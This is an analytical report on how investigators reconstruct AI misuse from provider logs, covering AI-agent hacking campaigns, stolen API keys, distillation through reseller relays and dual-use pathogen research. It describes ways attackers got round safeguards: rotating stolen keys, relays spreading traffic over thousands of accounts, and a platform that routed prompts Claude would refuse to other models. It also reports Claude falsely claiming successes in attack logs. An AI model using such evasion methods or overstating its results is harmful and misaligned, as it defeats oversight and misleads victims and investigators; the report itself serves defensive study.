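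Investigators can also compare how much data Claude takes in with how much it writes. GTG-1002's agents took in far more than they wrote, which Anthropic saw as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. A drawback of such detailed logs is that the provider keeps copies of what the attackers stole, potentially including victims' passwords and personal data.

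GTG-1002's agents also kept notes in files that listed the services they had discovered, the credentials and data they had taken, and the progress of each attack. These files let the operators resume after a break or hand the work to a colleague. The files were probably stored on the attackers' own computers, but the provider receives the text whenever an agent writes or reads a note.

This repetition can partly make up for a short retention period. Suppose an agent notes on day 1 that it has copied a company's staff list, and a new session loads the notes on day 100. By day 110, a provider with 30-day retention has deleted the original commands but still has the copy of the notes loaded on day 100. The investigator can learn about the theft, but only from a model-written summary.

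Shared notes can also help link accounts, since unrelated users are very unlikely to have the same list of targets and stolen passwords. Because hackers pass files to one another, the notes are better evidence that accounts are part of the same campaign than that they belong to the same person. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams, whose accounts might then contain the same notes.

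Some attackers give their agents more elaborate memory. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent stored information about the targets' systems in a separate memory database. If an agent retrieves only the facts it needs for its next step, the model's provider receives only fragments of the campaign's history.

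### When a logged success is not a breach

GTG-1002's logs contained false reports of success. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, and so does anyone who reads the logs later. An investigator who counted every reported success as real would overstate the damage and might alarm organisations that had lost nothing.

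| Record | What it is evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's summary or notes | What the operator read | The model may have invented or exaggerated the result |
| The command | What the agent tried to do | It may have failed or never run |
| The tool result | What came back to the model | It may come from a test machine, a decoy or software that the attacker altered |
| The victim's logs | What reached the victim's systems | They may be incomplete, or the intruder may have deleted them |

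A log entry that shows a successful attack may record a test in the attacker's own lab. Two groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report, GTG-10007 and GTG-50029, tried out attacks this way. If the log includes the address of the attacked machine, the address can often settle whether the attack was a test.

The attackers' own claims need checking too. One group gave an alarming account of an energy company, claiming that the group could remotely control electric car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this only as a claim. An investigator can also underestimate an attack, because a theft can succeed without its result ever going back to the model.

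Readers sometimes also confuse attempts with breaches. GTG-1002 used Claude to target about 30 organisations, but CyberScoop wrote that it had breached at least 30. Graham told Congress that most of the attempts had failed.

Google can sometimes compare prompts with attacks it sees elsewhere. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group called UNC6418 that used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. This connects the prompts to a real campaign, but it doesn't prove that any recipient fell for the messages.

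Google had weaker evidence about Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that used Gemini and other AI tools to research particular people, including some in Pakistan. The group soon went after similar targets there, but Google did not see it attack the people it had researched.

Google can make such comparisons more easily because it runs a large email service and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it depends more on victims and partners for confirmation.

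Without a provider's logs, investigators may have to infer AI use from what the attackers produced. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The program's tutorial-style comments and invented severity score helped convince Google that a model had contributed, though Google did not think the model was Gemini. Such clues can suggest that somebody used AI, but they can't identify the account or show what the person asked for.

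### Reconstructing GTG-20006 and GTG-10007

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and said they were not typical, so an ordinary investigation can probably recover less than these cases suggest.

GTG-20006 was a Russian-speaking espionage operation. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The operators used AI at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and modified the malware if so.

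Anthropic could describe individual thefts in detail because the operators relied on Claude so heavily. They exported the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. They also copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and spent several days studying a drone vision system whose development kit they had stolen.

The number of targets is much less precise than these details. Anthropic counted organisations that appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live attacks, so the total can include both an organisation that was only named on a list and a company that lost its mailboxes. Anthropic also reported that the group had scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. That alone is more than 20, so the total is either a very loose minimum or leaves out some organisations that the group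 only scanned.

Other companies' work supports part of the account. The group hacked suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to redirect guests and infect their devices, a method Microsoft described in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic also said its attribution was consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

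This agreement is stronger evidence if the companies reached their conclusions separately. Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners, so their reports could rest partly on the same evidence. Microsoft's findings would be strong confirmation if they came from infected devices or hotel networks, since Anthropic can't see those directly.

Anthropic came closer to identifying individuals in the case of GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in the city of Changsha. It found that two of them were undergraduates, and that one had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic did not explain how it learned this. A student could have revealed all of it by using the same Claude account for hacking, coursework and job applications, even if a proxy hid the student's network address.

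The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's internal systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its agents kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next. Thirteen of the agents also collected public material on a schedule, including pages from American military websites.

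Anthropic reported that the operators directed their hands-on efforts only at victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the citizen records coming from abroad. Perhaps automated agents retrieved the records without a person directing each step. That would make it harder to establish what the students intended, because somebody who runs an agent against fifty organisations may not know at the time which ones it has entered.

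Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not say that a government had ordered it. The material the agents collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but ambitious students might gather the same material to impress an employer. Anthropic knew a good deal about who the operators were but much less about whom they worked for, if anyone. In the GTG-1002 case, it was confident about the sponsor but did not publicly identify any individuals.

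The scale and skill of an attack have also become poor guides to who is behind it. Investigators could once treat a large, well-built operation as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic now considers this unreliable because a lone hacker with AI agents can do work that used to require a team.

### Stolen API keys

Account linkage usually means finding several accounts that belong to one person, but when somebody steals an API key, investigators have to separate two users whose requests arrive under the same account. Anthropic noted that a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and disguise their activity as the owner's.

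GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, a person who hacks for political reasons. For a month in the spring of 2026, the hacker attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys. Companies had accidentally left these keys in public software packages, and the hacker rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had gained internal access to at least 14.

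GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. They stole AI keys from several victims and used one key for roughly three weeks. During that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment card details.

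GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, stole keys for several providers' models from a company that supplies AI services, then switched from its own key to the stolen ones while attacks were under way. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to gain access to an unreleased Claude model.

In all these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic. More stolen keys may now be in circulation. Google warned in May 2026 that criminals had tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, which could have exposed many companies' keys. SecurityBrief US reports that Google later found average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026. Since brokers resell keys, the person who used a stolen key may have no connection to the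 person who stole it.

### Separating a thief from the owner

Several signals can help to distinguish two users of one key.

| Signal | How it can separate them | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The owner's requests come from a few known servers | The thief works from inside the owner's network |
| System prompt and tools | The owner's chatbot sends the same instructions every time | The owner's programmers also use agents for varied work |
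| Time and volume | An agent runs all night on a key that is normally quiet | The owner's traffic is heavy enough to hide it |
| Subject | The owner answers customers' questions and the thief attacks a political party | The owner is a security firm that tests its clients' defences |
| The same campaign on other keys | Unrelated companies would not share a target list | The thief uses only one key |

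Anthropic has not explained which signals it used, but some of the thieves' habits would have helped it. The shop for stolen cards belonged to a criminal whom Anthropic had studied in other ways, so it could tie requests on the victim's key to him if they involved the shop's code. GTG-50020 moved unfinished attacks to a new key, and the same targets and notes may have moved with them. GTG-50029 rotated keys to make each owner's traffic look normal, but a provider that compared the keys would have seen the same campaign under several unrelated companies, which one owner's misconduct could not easily explain.

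Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that tools for pooling API keys can mask individual traffic patterns, and suggests that providers analyse the network infrastructure associated with such tools. Relays serving many customers also mask individual traffic patterns.

Even a good sorting rule can mislabel many sessions on a busy key. Suppose a company's key carries 20,000 sessions in three weeks, of which a thief ran 400. The provider's rule correctly labels 95% of the thief's sessions but wrongly assigns 1% of the owner's sessions to the thief. It therefore attributes 576 sessions to the thief, of which 196, about a third, belong to the owner. It also leaves 20 of the thief's sessions in the owner's record.

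Both errors can hurt the owner. Investigators may read the 196 sessions as evidence of an attack, although they contain only confidential work. The 20 sessions left behind are probably worse, because they make the owner look like a hacker. The provider might ban the company, and a victim or the police might accuse it. If nobody suspected theft, the owner would get the blame for all 400.

Investigators can't assume that the key's owner is innocent. A dishonest company could attack a competitor and say that somebody had stolen its key, or an employee could misuse the key without the company's knowledge. A claim of theft is more believable if there is evidence that the key was stolen before the attack, or if the same campaign also used other companies' keys.

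Someone who steals a key may also benefit from the owner's retention terms. If the owner is a hospital with zero data retention, Anthropic would normally delete the thief's prompts along with the hospital's, except in sessions that its systems flag. Even under the ordinary 30-day period, the earliest unflagged records of a month-long campaign like GTG-50029's would expire at about the time the campaign ended.

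### What the owner's logs can settle

The owner can often separate the two sets of requests better than the provider can. If its software records an identifier for every request it sends, investigators can compare those identifiers with the provider's records. Requests that appear only in the provider's records came from somewhere else. Dai and colleagues used a similar comparison to detect alterations in agents' logs.

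The method fails if the company's list is incomplete. A programmer who copied the key to a laptop and used it at home would make requests that the company's software didn't record. Those requests would look like the thief's, so investigators should ask who had the key before treating every unmatched request as an attack. They should also check whether an owner under suspicion could have edited the list.

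The owner's other records may show how and when the key leaked. The date matters because a leak in April can't explain an attack that used the key in March. A company can look up when it published a software package containing the key, or search for signs of an intrusion. According to SecurityBrief US, Google found malware that searches coding assistants' settings files, some of which contain keys in plain text.

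Replacing the key gives investigators another clue. If the company installs the new key only on its own servers and the suspicious requests stop, somebody was probably using a copy of the old key. That person could be an employee who did not receive the new key, so the test is better at ruling out the company's servers than its staff.

Bills can help too, because the owner usually pays for the thief's use. A small company would notice if its monthly charge rose from $50 to $5,000. But in the example with 20,000 sessions, the thief's 400 add only about 2% to the bill if sessions cost roughly the same, and an accountant could easily overlook that.

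An owner may hesitate to share all this, since the logs could reveal its poor security and its customers' private requests. But the owner also has the most to gain from proving which requests it did not send. A provider could limit what the owner has to reveal by first asking only for request identifiers and times, then asking for content only where the owner's list differs from the provider's.

Some intruders use a victim's cloud account without stealing an AI key. SecurityBrief US describes an attacker who entered a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. If the company had never used those services, investigators would have no legitimate requests to separate from the attacker's.

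The records are harder to find if the intruder installs a model instead of using Claude. SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, in which the attackers ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts. Investigators would have to look for the prompts in the victim's cloud account, where the intruder may have had enough access to delete them.

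## Large-scale copying of Claude through resellers

When somebody steals an API key, investigators have to separate the thief's requests from the owner's. A reseller relay creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, and the provider sees the relay rather than the customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security, and Chinese AI companies that want to use it generally go through relays.

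According to Anthropic, several of these companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer puts a large set of questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. AI companies, including Anthropic, routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors copying Claude secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

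### How a relay hides its customers

A relay can spread one customer's requests over thousands of accounts, so that each account looks lightly used. It can also send many unrelated customers' requests through one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic later found a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of them a virus researcher.

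The usual signals for linking accounts can therefore lead an investigator to the wrong party. If 5,000 accounts share payment cards and network addresses, the investigator can reasonably conclude that one relay runs them all, but still won't know who is asking the questions. To find out, the investigator has to sort individual requests.

Suppose a relay carries 10 million exchanges in a month, 6 million from an AI company and 4 million from ordinary programmers, and spreads them evenly over its accounts. Attributing every account to the company would overstate its use by 4 million exchanges. A classifier for the company's repetitive prompts might detect 90% of its exchanges and wrongly include 2% of the programmers'. The estimate would then be 5.48 million, much closer to the true 6 million, but 80,000 of those exchanges would have come from unrelated programmers.

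Anthropic found this kind of mixing in accounts that carried requests for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. Some of these accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi.

A company can collect Claude's answers without sending any requests. Some relays save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors. Comparing accounts would not reveal such a purchase. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchase.

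### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In September Anthropic accused seven companies and gave new totals for five of them. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the sum of these totals at roughly 190 million exchanges. The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the table also gives a daily average.

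| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380, for customer requests relayed in ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No number |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
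| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The short periods may also reflect how long Anthropic watched rather than how long the copying lasted. If Anthropic normally deletes unflagged API content within 30 days, then when it noticed a campaign, it would not have had complete records from much more than 30 days earlier.

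The number of requests per account varied even more. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Many programmers use Claude more than that, so a limit on each account's volume would have caught these accounts only if the relay's other customers were also using them heavily. On Alibaba's busiest day, nearly 3 million exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. An account like that stands out more, though a programmer running several coding agents could make as many requests.

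In a letter to US senators on 10 June, Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Even if all of those exchanges took place in May and June, the September total contains at least 122 million more. Spread over the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, those additional exchanges would average about 2.2 million a day, which is possible because it is below the reported peak. Anthropic may also have found older exchanges that it had missed. It has not explained the difference, or how the 25,000 accounts relate to the two pools it described later.

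### Attributing accounts to a company

Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well against a relay, because the relay replaces them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the activity so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It also uses classifiers to detect distillation and can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

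The bans did not stop the copying. Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, yet by the summer it was counting far more exchanges from both. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Anthropic knew about Alibaba by 10 June at the latest, and Alibaba's campaign continued into July.

The signals Anthropic named in February were correlated IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. These signals are good evidence that accounts belong together, but a relay with one billing system and one routing program could also produce them.

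The metadata seems to have been more revealing. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Such matches can identify the customer behind the relay, but their strength depends on which details matched, and Anthropic did not say. A work email address would be nearly conclusive, while a job title would prove very little.

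For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. The speed of the switch suggests that one customer controlled the traffic, but many heavy users would want the newest model just as soon.

In September Anthropic again expressed high confidence, but did not list its signals for each company. The content of the requests may have helped identify the companies, since Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude for their own AI research. Those requests could contain unpublished code or internal project names, which an outsider would be unlikely to produce by accident.

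Anthropic's case against MiniMax in September was more circumstantial. It reported that MiniMax runs a relay through a shell company, which hides the connection, and that the relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic took this as a sign that MiniMax set up the relay to harvest exchanges for training. That may be true, but MiniMax could also be running it to make money by reselling American models in places where people can't buy them, and leaving out its own models would help hide its involvement. Anthropic did not explain how it established that MiniMax owns the relay.

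Readers can't check most of this. In the same report, Anthropic published network addresses and domains for a group of fake dating apps, but none for the distillation campaigns. It gave no error rate for its attributions and did not explain how it divided traffic from accounts that several companies shared. It also did not define "exchange". A coding agent can send dozens of requests for one task, so 151 million exchanges may represent far fewer separate questions.

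It is even harder to establish whether the answers improved the models trained on them. Anthropic said Alibaba had used them to train three versions of Qwen. Anthropic's logs may contain some of the training code, but the training took place on other people's computers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted that the gain from a distillation campaign is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability being copied and the model being trained.

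### Replies and outside assessments

The companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

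The Chinese government has been more outspoken. In July its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. These points are compatible, since a company can distil its own models, but the second doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The ministry rejected similar American accusations as groundless in September. That month, the foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own research and open cooperation, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Both September statements came before Anthropic's report, so neither responds to its details.

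Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the June accusations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance. SenseTime appeared on Anthropic's list in September. Anthropic has an interest too, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that critics called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its own models on material scraped from the internet, but this criticism has no bearing on who controlled the accounts.

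The US government backed the general accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies described campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) gives the agencies' list of six companies. Five are also among Anthropic's seven. The agencies' list adds StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have had separate evidence from other AI companies or from their own intelligence work. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the two lists may overlap partly because they draw on the same logs.

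American officials have also made claims that go beyond Anthropic's published evidence. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and some credited K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report didn't provide the missing evidence. It said that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable. The only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Fable had also been available for less than seven weeks when Moonshot released K3.

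### The people whose requests reached Claude

Companies that distil a model usually write the prompts themselves or generate them with software, but three of the Chinese companies used their own customers' conversations, which can contain private information. In February, after describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that distillation does not typically put average users at risk. That is reasonable when the prompts contain nobody's private information.

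According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding agents. Xiaomi seems to have answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then sent the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, so its customers would have had even less chance of noticing Claude's involvement.

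Anthropic's staff or software read enough of these conversations to describe several of the people involved.

| Company the user chose | Who the user was, according to Anthropic | What reached Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Somebody probably affiliated with the Chinese military | Surveillance data on one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu |
| Moonshot | An engineer at a large state-owned company | Internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies |
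| DeepSeek | An employee of a Chinese technology company | Specifications, organisation and goals of a major AI programme |
| DeepSeek | An IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency | Working credentials for a government database |
| DeepSeek | Engineers building a police case management system | A tool that checks people's movements against police records by national ID number |
| Xiaomi | Hundreds of users, writing in at least a dozen languages | Names, contact details and company data |

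Some of the people affected were not users. The person tracked by cameras in Chengdu may never have used a chatbot, and a police database can hold records on millions of people who had no say in where the database's engineers sent their code. Many of the exchanges also came through model routing services, which let developers send requests to many companies' models from one place. Americans and Europeans commonly use these services. Anthropic had no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data, but that does not rule it out.

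Anthropic's statements about whether users were told are inconsistent. It wrote that companies had rerouted requests without their users' knowledge or permission, but also that it did "not know if Moonshot notified their customers". It wrote that DeepSeek had relayed exchanges without informing its customers, then that those customers were "likely" unaware. The cautious statements fit the evidence better, because one can't tell from the requests what Moonshot or DeepSeek told its customers elsewhere. A sentence in the terms of service might legally count as notice, though few users would have read it.

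Anthropic did not report notifying the affected users itself, or warning the owners of the working credentials, who could have replaced them at once. The published cases leave out names, which gives the users some protection. But a state-owned company that reads about an engineer, an internal system and several companies' credentials may be able to identify the engineer, who could then get in trouble for a leak that Moonshot caused.

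Ordinary privacy controls do little for these users. A Kimi user can ask Moonshot to delete a chat, but that wouldn't delete Anthropic's copy or any the relay saved. The user also has no Anthropic account to delete the chat from and no reason to ask Anthropic to delete it. If Anthropic treats the relayed requests as flagged content, it may keep them for up to two years because of what Moonshot did, even if the user broke no rule. Anthropic has not said how long it keeps this material or who may read it.

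Some reading was probably unavoidable, because a person or software has to look at a request's content to tell whether it came from a customer or Moonshot wrote it for training. Without that work, the public would not have learned that the companies were forwarding private data. But establishing that a user was probably connected to the Chinese military takes closer reading, and it did not help link the accounts to Moonshot. Anthropic could have measured how much private data was exposed by having software count names and credentials in a sample of the requests, with people reading only the cases where somebody needed a warning.

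Notifying users individually would be difficult. Anthropic sees the relay's account details rather than the user's, though some conversations contain the user's email address. An unexpected message from an American company could also endanger someone who works for the Chinese police. The routing services could more easily notify developers in the US and Europe, since they know their customers and which model each one selected. Anthropic could give these services the exact dates and ask them to warn everyone who used the affected models. Anthropic has not named the services or said whether it contacted them.

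China's internet regulator could find out more by comparing the companies' routing records with Anthropic's findings, which no outside reader can do. It summoned all seven companies and is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the user data, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* and Stan. Sputnik added that officials had visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. As of late September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty. It is reportedly worried that military, police and corporate data reached an American company, so even a thorough investigation may do little to help a programmer in Europe whose code was routed the same way.

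## Pathogen research through relays and zero data retention

Scientists also use relays to reach Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases of biology research that could have helped prevent disease or make a weapon. Anthropic could often tell from the stored records what the researchers were doing, but could never establish why.

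### The blocked grant application

In May 2026, a classifier that screens for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

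The classifier had blocked every exchange associated with the request. Anthropic still investigated further because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

The investigation led to a platform that dozens of life scientists used to access AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American servers to get around Anthropic's regional blocks, and it used a service with zero data retention, so the prompts and replies were normally not stored. Anthropic wrote that the platform used this service to hide content. That is plausible, since the platform was already disguising its location, but scientists with unpublished results also have ordinary reasons to want their prompts deleted.

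Anthropic did not explain how it could read the application. It wrote that the request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, so perhaps this one took a different route. Or the classifier may have flagged the session, and Anthropic can keep flagged sessions even when a customer has zero data retention.

### What the developers gave away

The platform's developers were less careful with their own work than with their customers'. They built the platform using Claude, which they accessed through unauthorised resellers and fake accounts without zero retention. In those sessions, they described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals. They also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse.

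Anthropic could therefore learn how the platform worked and what sort of people used it, but the developers' sessions did not show what each scientist had asked or how much Claude had helped. Anthropic also did not publish how many of the dozens of researchers were doing work like the chikungunya project. One blocked application is weak evidence about the other researchers, who may have used the platform only for harmless work.

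Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic did not explain why those partners had not blocked the platform.

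In the new activity, the developers changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. They also added a test that failed if a prompt that Claude normally rejects was sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. If the code worked, the most worrying prompts went to other companies, which would hold any record of them. Someone who read only Anthropic's logs might conclude that the researchers had moved on to safer subjects.

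Claude also helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs, from which Anthropic reasonably inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. But Anthropic had already treated its original findings as evidence that such research was "ongoing", which a funding application alone can't establish. The later documents emphasised that the altered viruses had lost functions rather than gained them. The researchers may have changed their wording to avoid attention, or they may have been describing their results accurately. The edited drafts can't show which explanation is right, though laboratory records could.

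### Three cases with fuller records

Another investigation concerned the relay account that a virus researcher shared with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Somebody had opened the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and the operator logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. These signals linked the account to its operator but did not help identify the customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

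One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Its classifiers did not block the work, which focused explicitly on weakening a virus.

The hour covers only the drafting. The researcher may have spent months thinking about the subject first, and Anthropic did not report whether the application was good or won funding. Still, Anthropic had Claude's replies, so it could describe what Claude contributed.

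In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using an American server to hide their location. Classifiers on the stronger Claude models limited the researcher to the weakest ones. Anthropic examined the exchanges in detail and judged that Claude had provided mainly clerical help. Without Claude's replies, an investigator who had only the prompts or the account's log metadata could easily have assumed that the help was much more serious.

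In one case, a researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. The researcher may have been trying to conceal dangerous work, though scientists also hide details from rivals. Anthropic banned the researcher's accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, a violation that is much easier to prove than intent to make a weapon.

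### Research without a known intention

Anthropic wrote of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, but it named chikungunya. A colleague who knows which military institute applied for a chikungunya grant that spring may be able to identify the scientists involved.

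Anthropic's Jacob Klein was equally cautious in an interview for Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning. Andrew Weber, a former senior US defence official who reviewed the report before its release, went much further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence doesn't establish that any of the researchers was developing a weapon, though Weber may know things about these countries' programmes that Anthropic did not publish.

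More complete logs might not have settled the matter. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Scientists in that position would write honest, harmless-looking prompts, so investigators couldn't clear even an innocent scientist from chat logs alone. They would need other evidence, such as who paid for the research and what the laboratory did with the results.

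Press coverage also gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped more than it did. Claude drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application and worked largely unimpeded in both toxin cases, but the subtitle of physician Céline Gounder's article *Anthropic report* (2026) says the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". Gounder's point that Anthropic acted voluntarily is better supported. According to Common Dreams, Congressman Greg Casar also complained that the action was voluntary, and he called for a law against such uses of AI.

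### Searching by institution

Anthropic also searched for misuse by examining 30 days of activity associated with what it called "adversarial state institutions", and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could be used for benefit or harm.

"Most" of 35 projects means at least 18, and each could involve several people. Anthropic did not publish how many projects were concerning, how many accounts it searched, or how much of the material its staff read. It also did not define an adversarial state institution, a term that could cover a large public university as well as a weapons laboratory.

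An institutional search has one clear advantage over a classifier, which is that it takes the sender into account. The same request can deserve more scrutiny when it comes from a military laboratory rather than a children's hospital. Knowing the institution also helps when the text itself breaks no rule, as with the orthopoxvirus application. But a military connection is only a reason to look more closely, because armies also study mosquito-borne diseases to protect their soldiers.

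The search probably works best on grant applications and progress reports, because they name the institution. Someone who asks a narrow laboratory question has no reason to mention an employer. The search would also miss unflagged prompts sent under zero data retention. The total may therefore be much higher than the 35 projects Anthropic could see.

The search could also pick up people only loosely connected to an institution, such as foreign co-authors or students applying for jobs there. If, to use invented numbers, five of the 35 projects were concerning and each had three researchers, Anthropic would have examined the work of 90 people on harmless projects to find the 15 on the concerning ones.

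Many of those 90 may have broken Anthropic's regional rules, which would justify closing their accounts but is a weaker reason for reading their unpublished research. Anthropic has not said whether it banned them, kept their material or gave their names to any government. A company that runs such searches should at least publish how many people it examined and how many it cleared.

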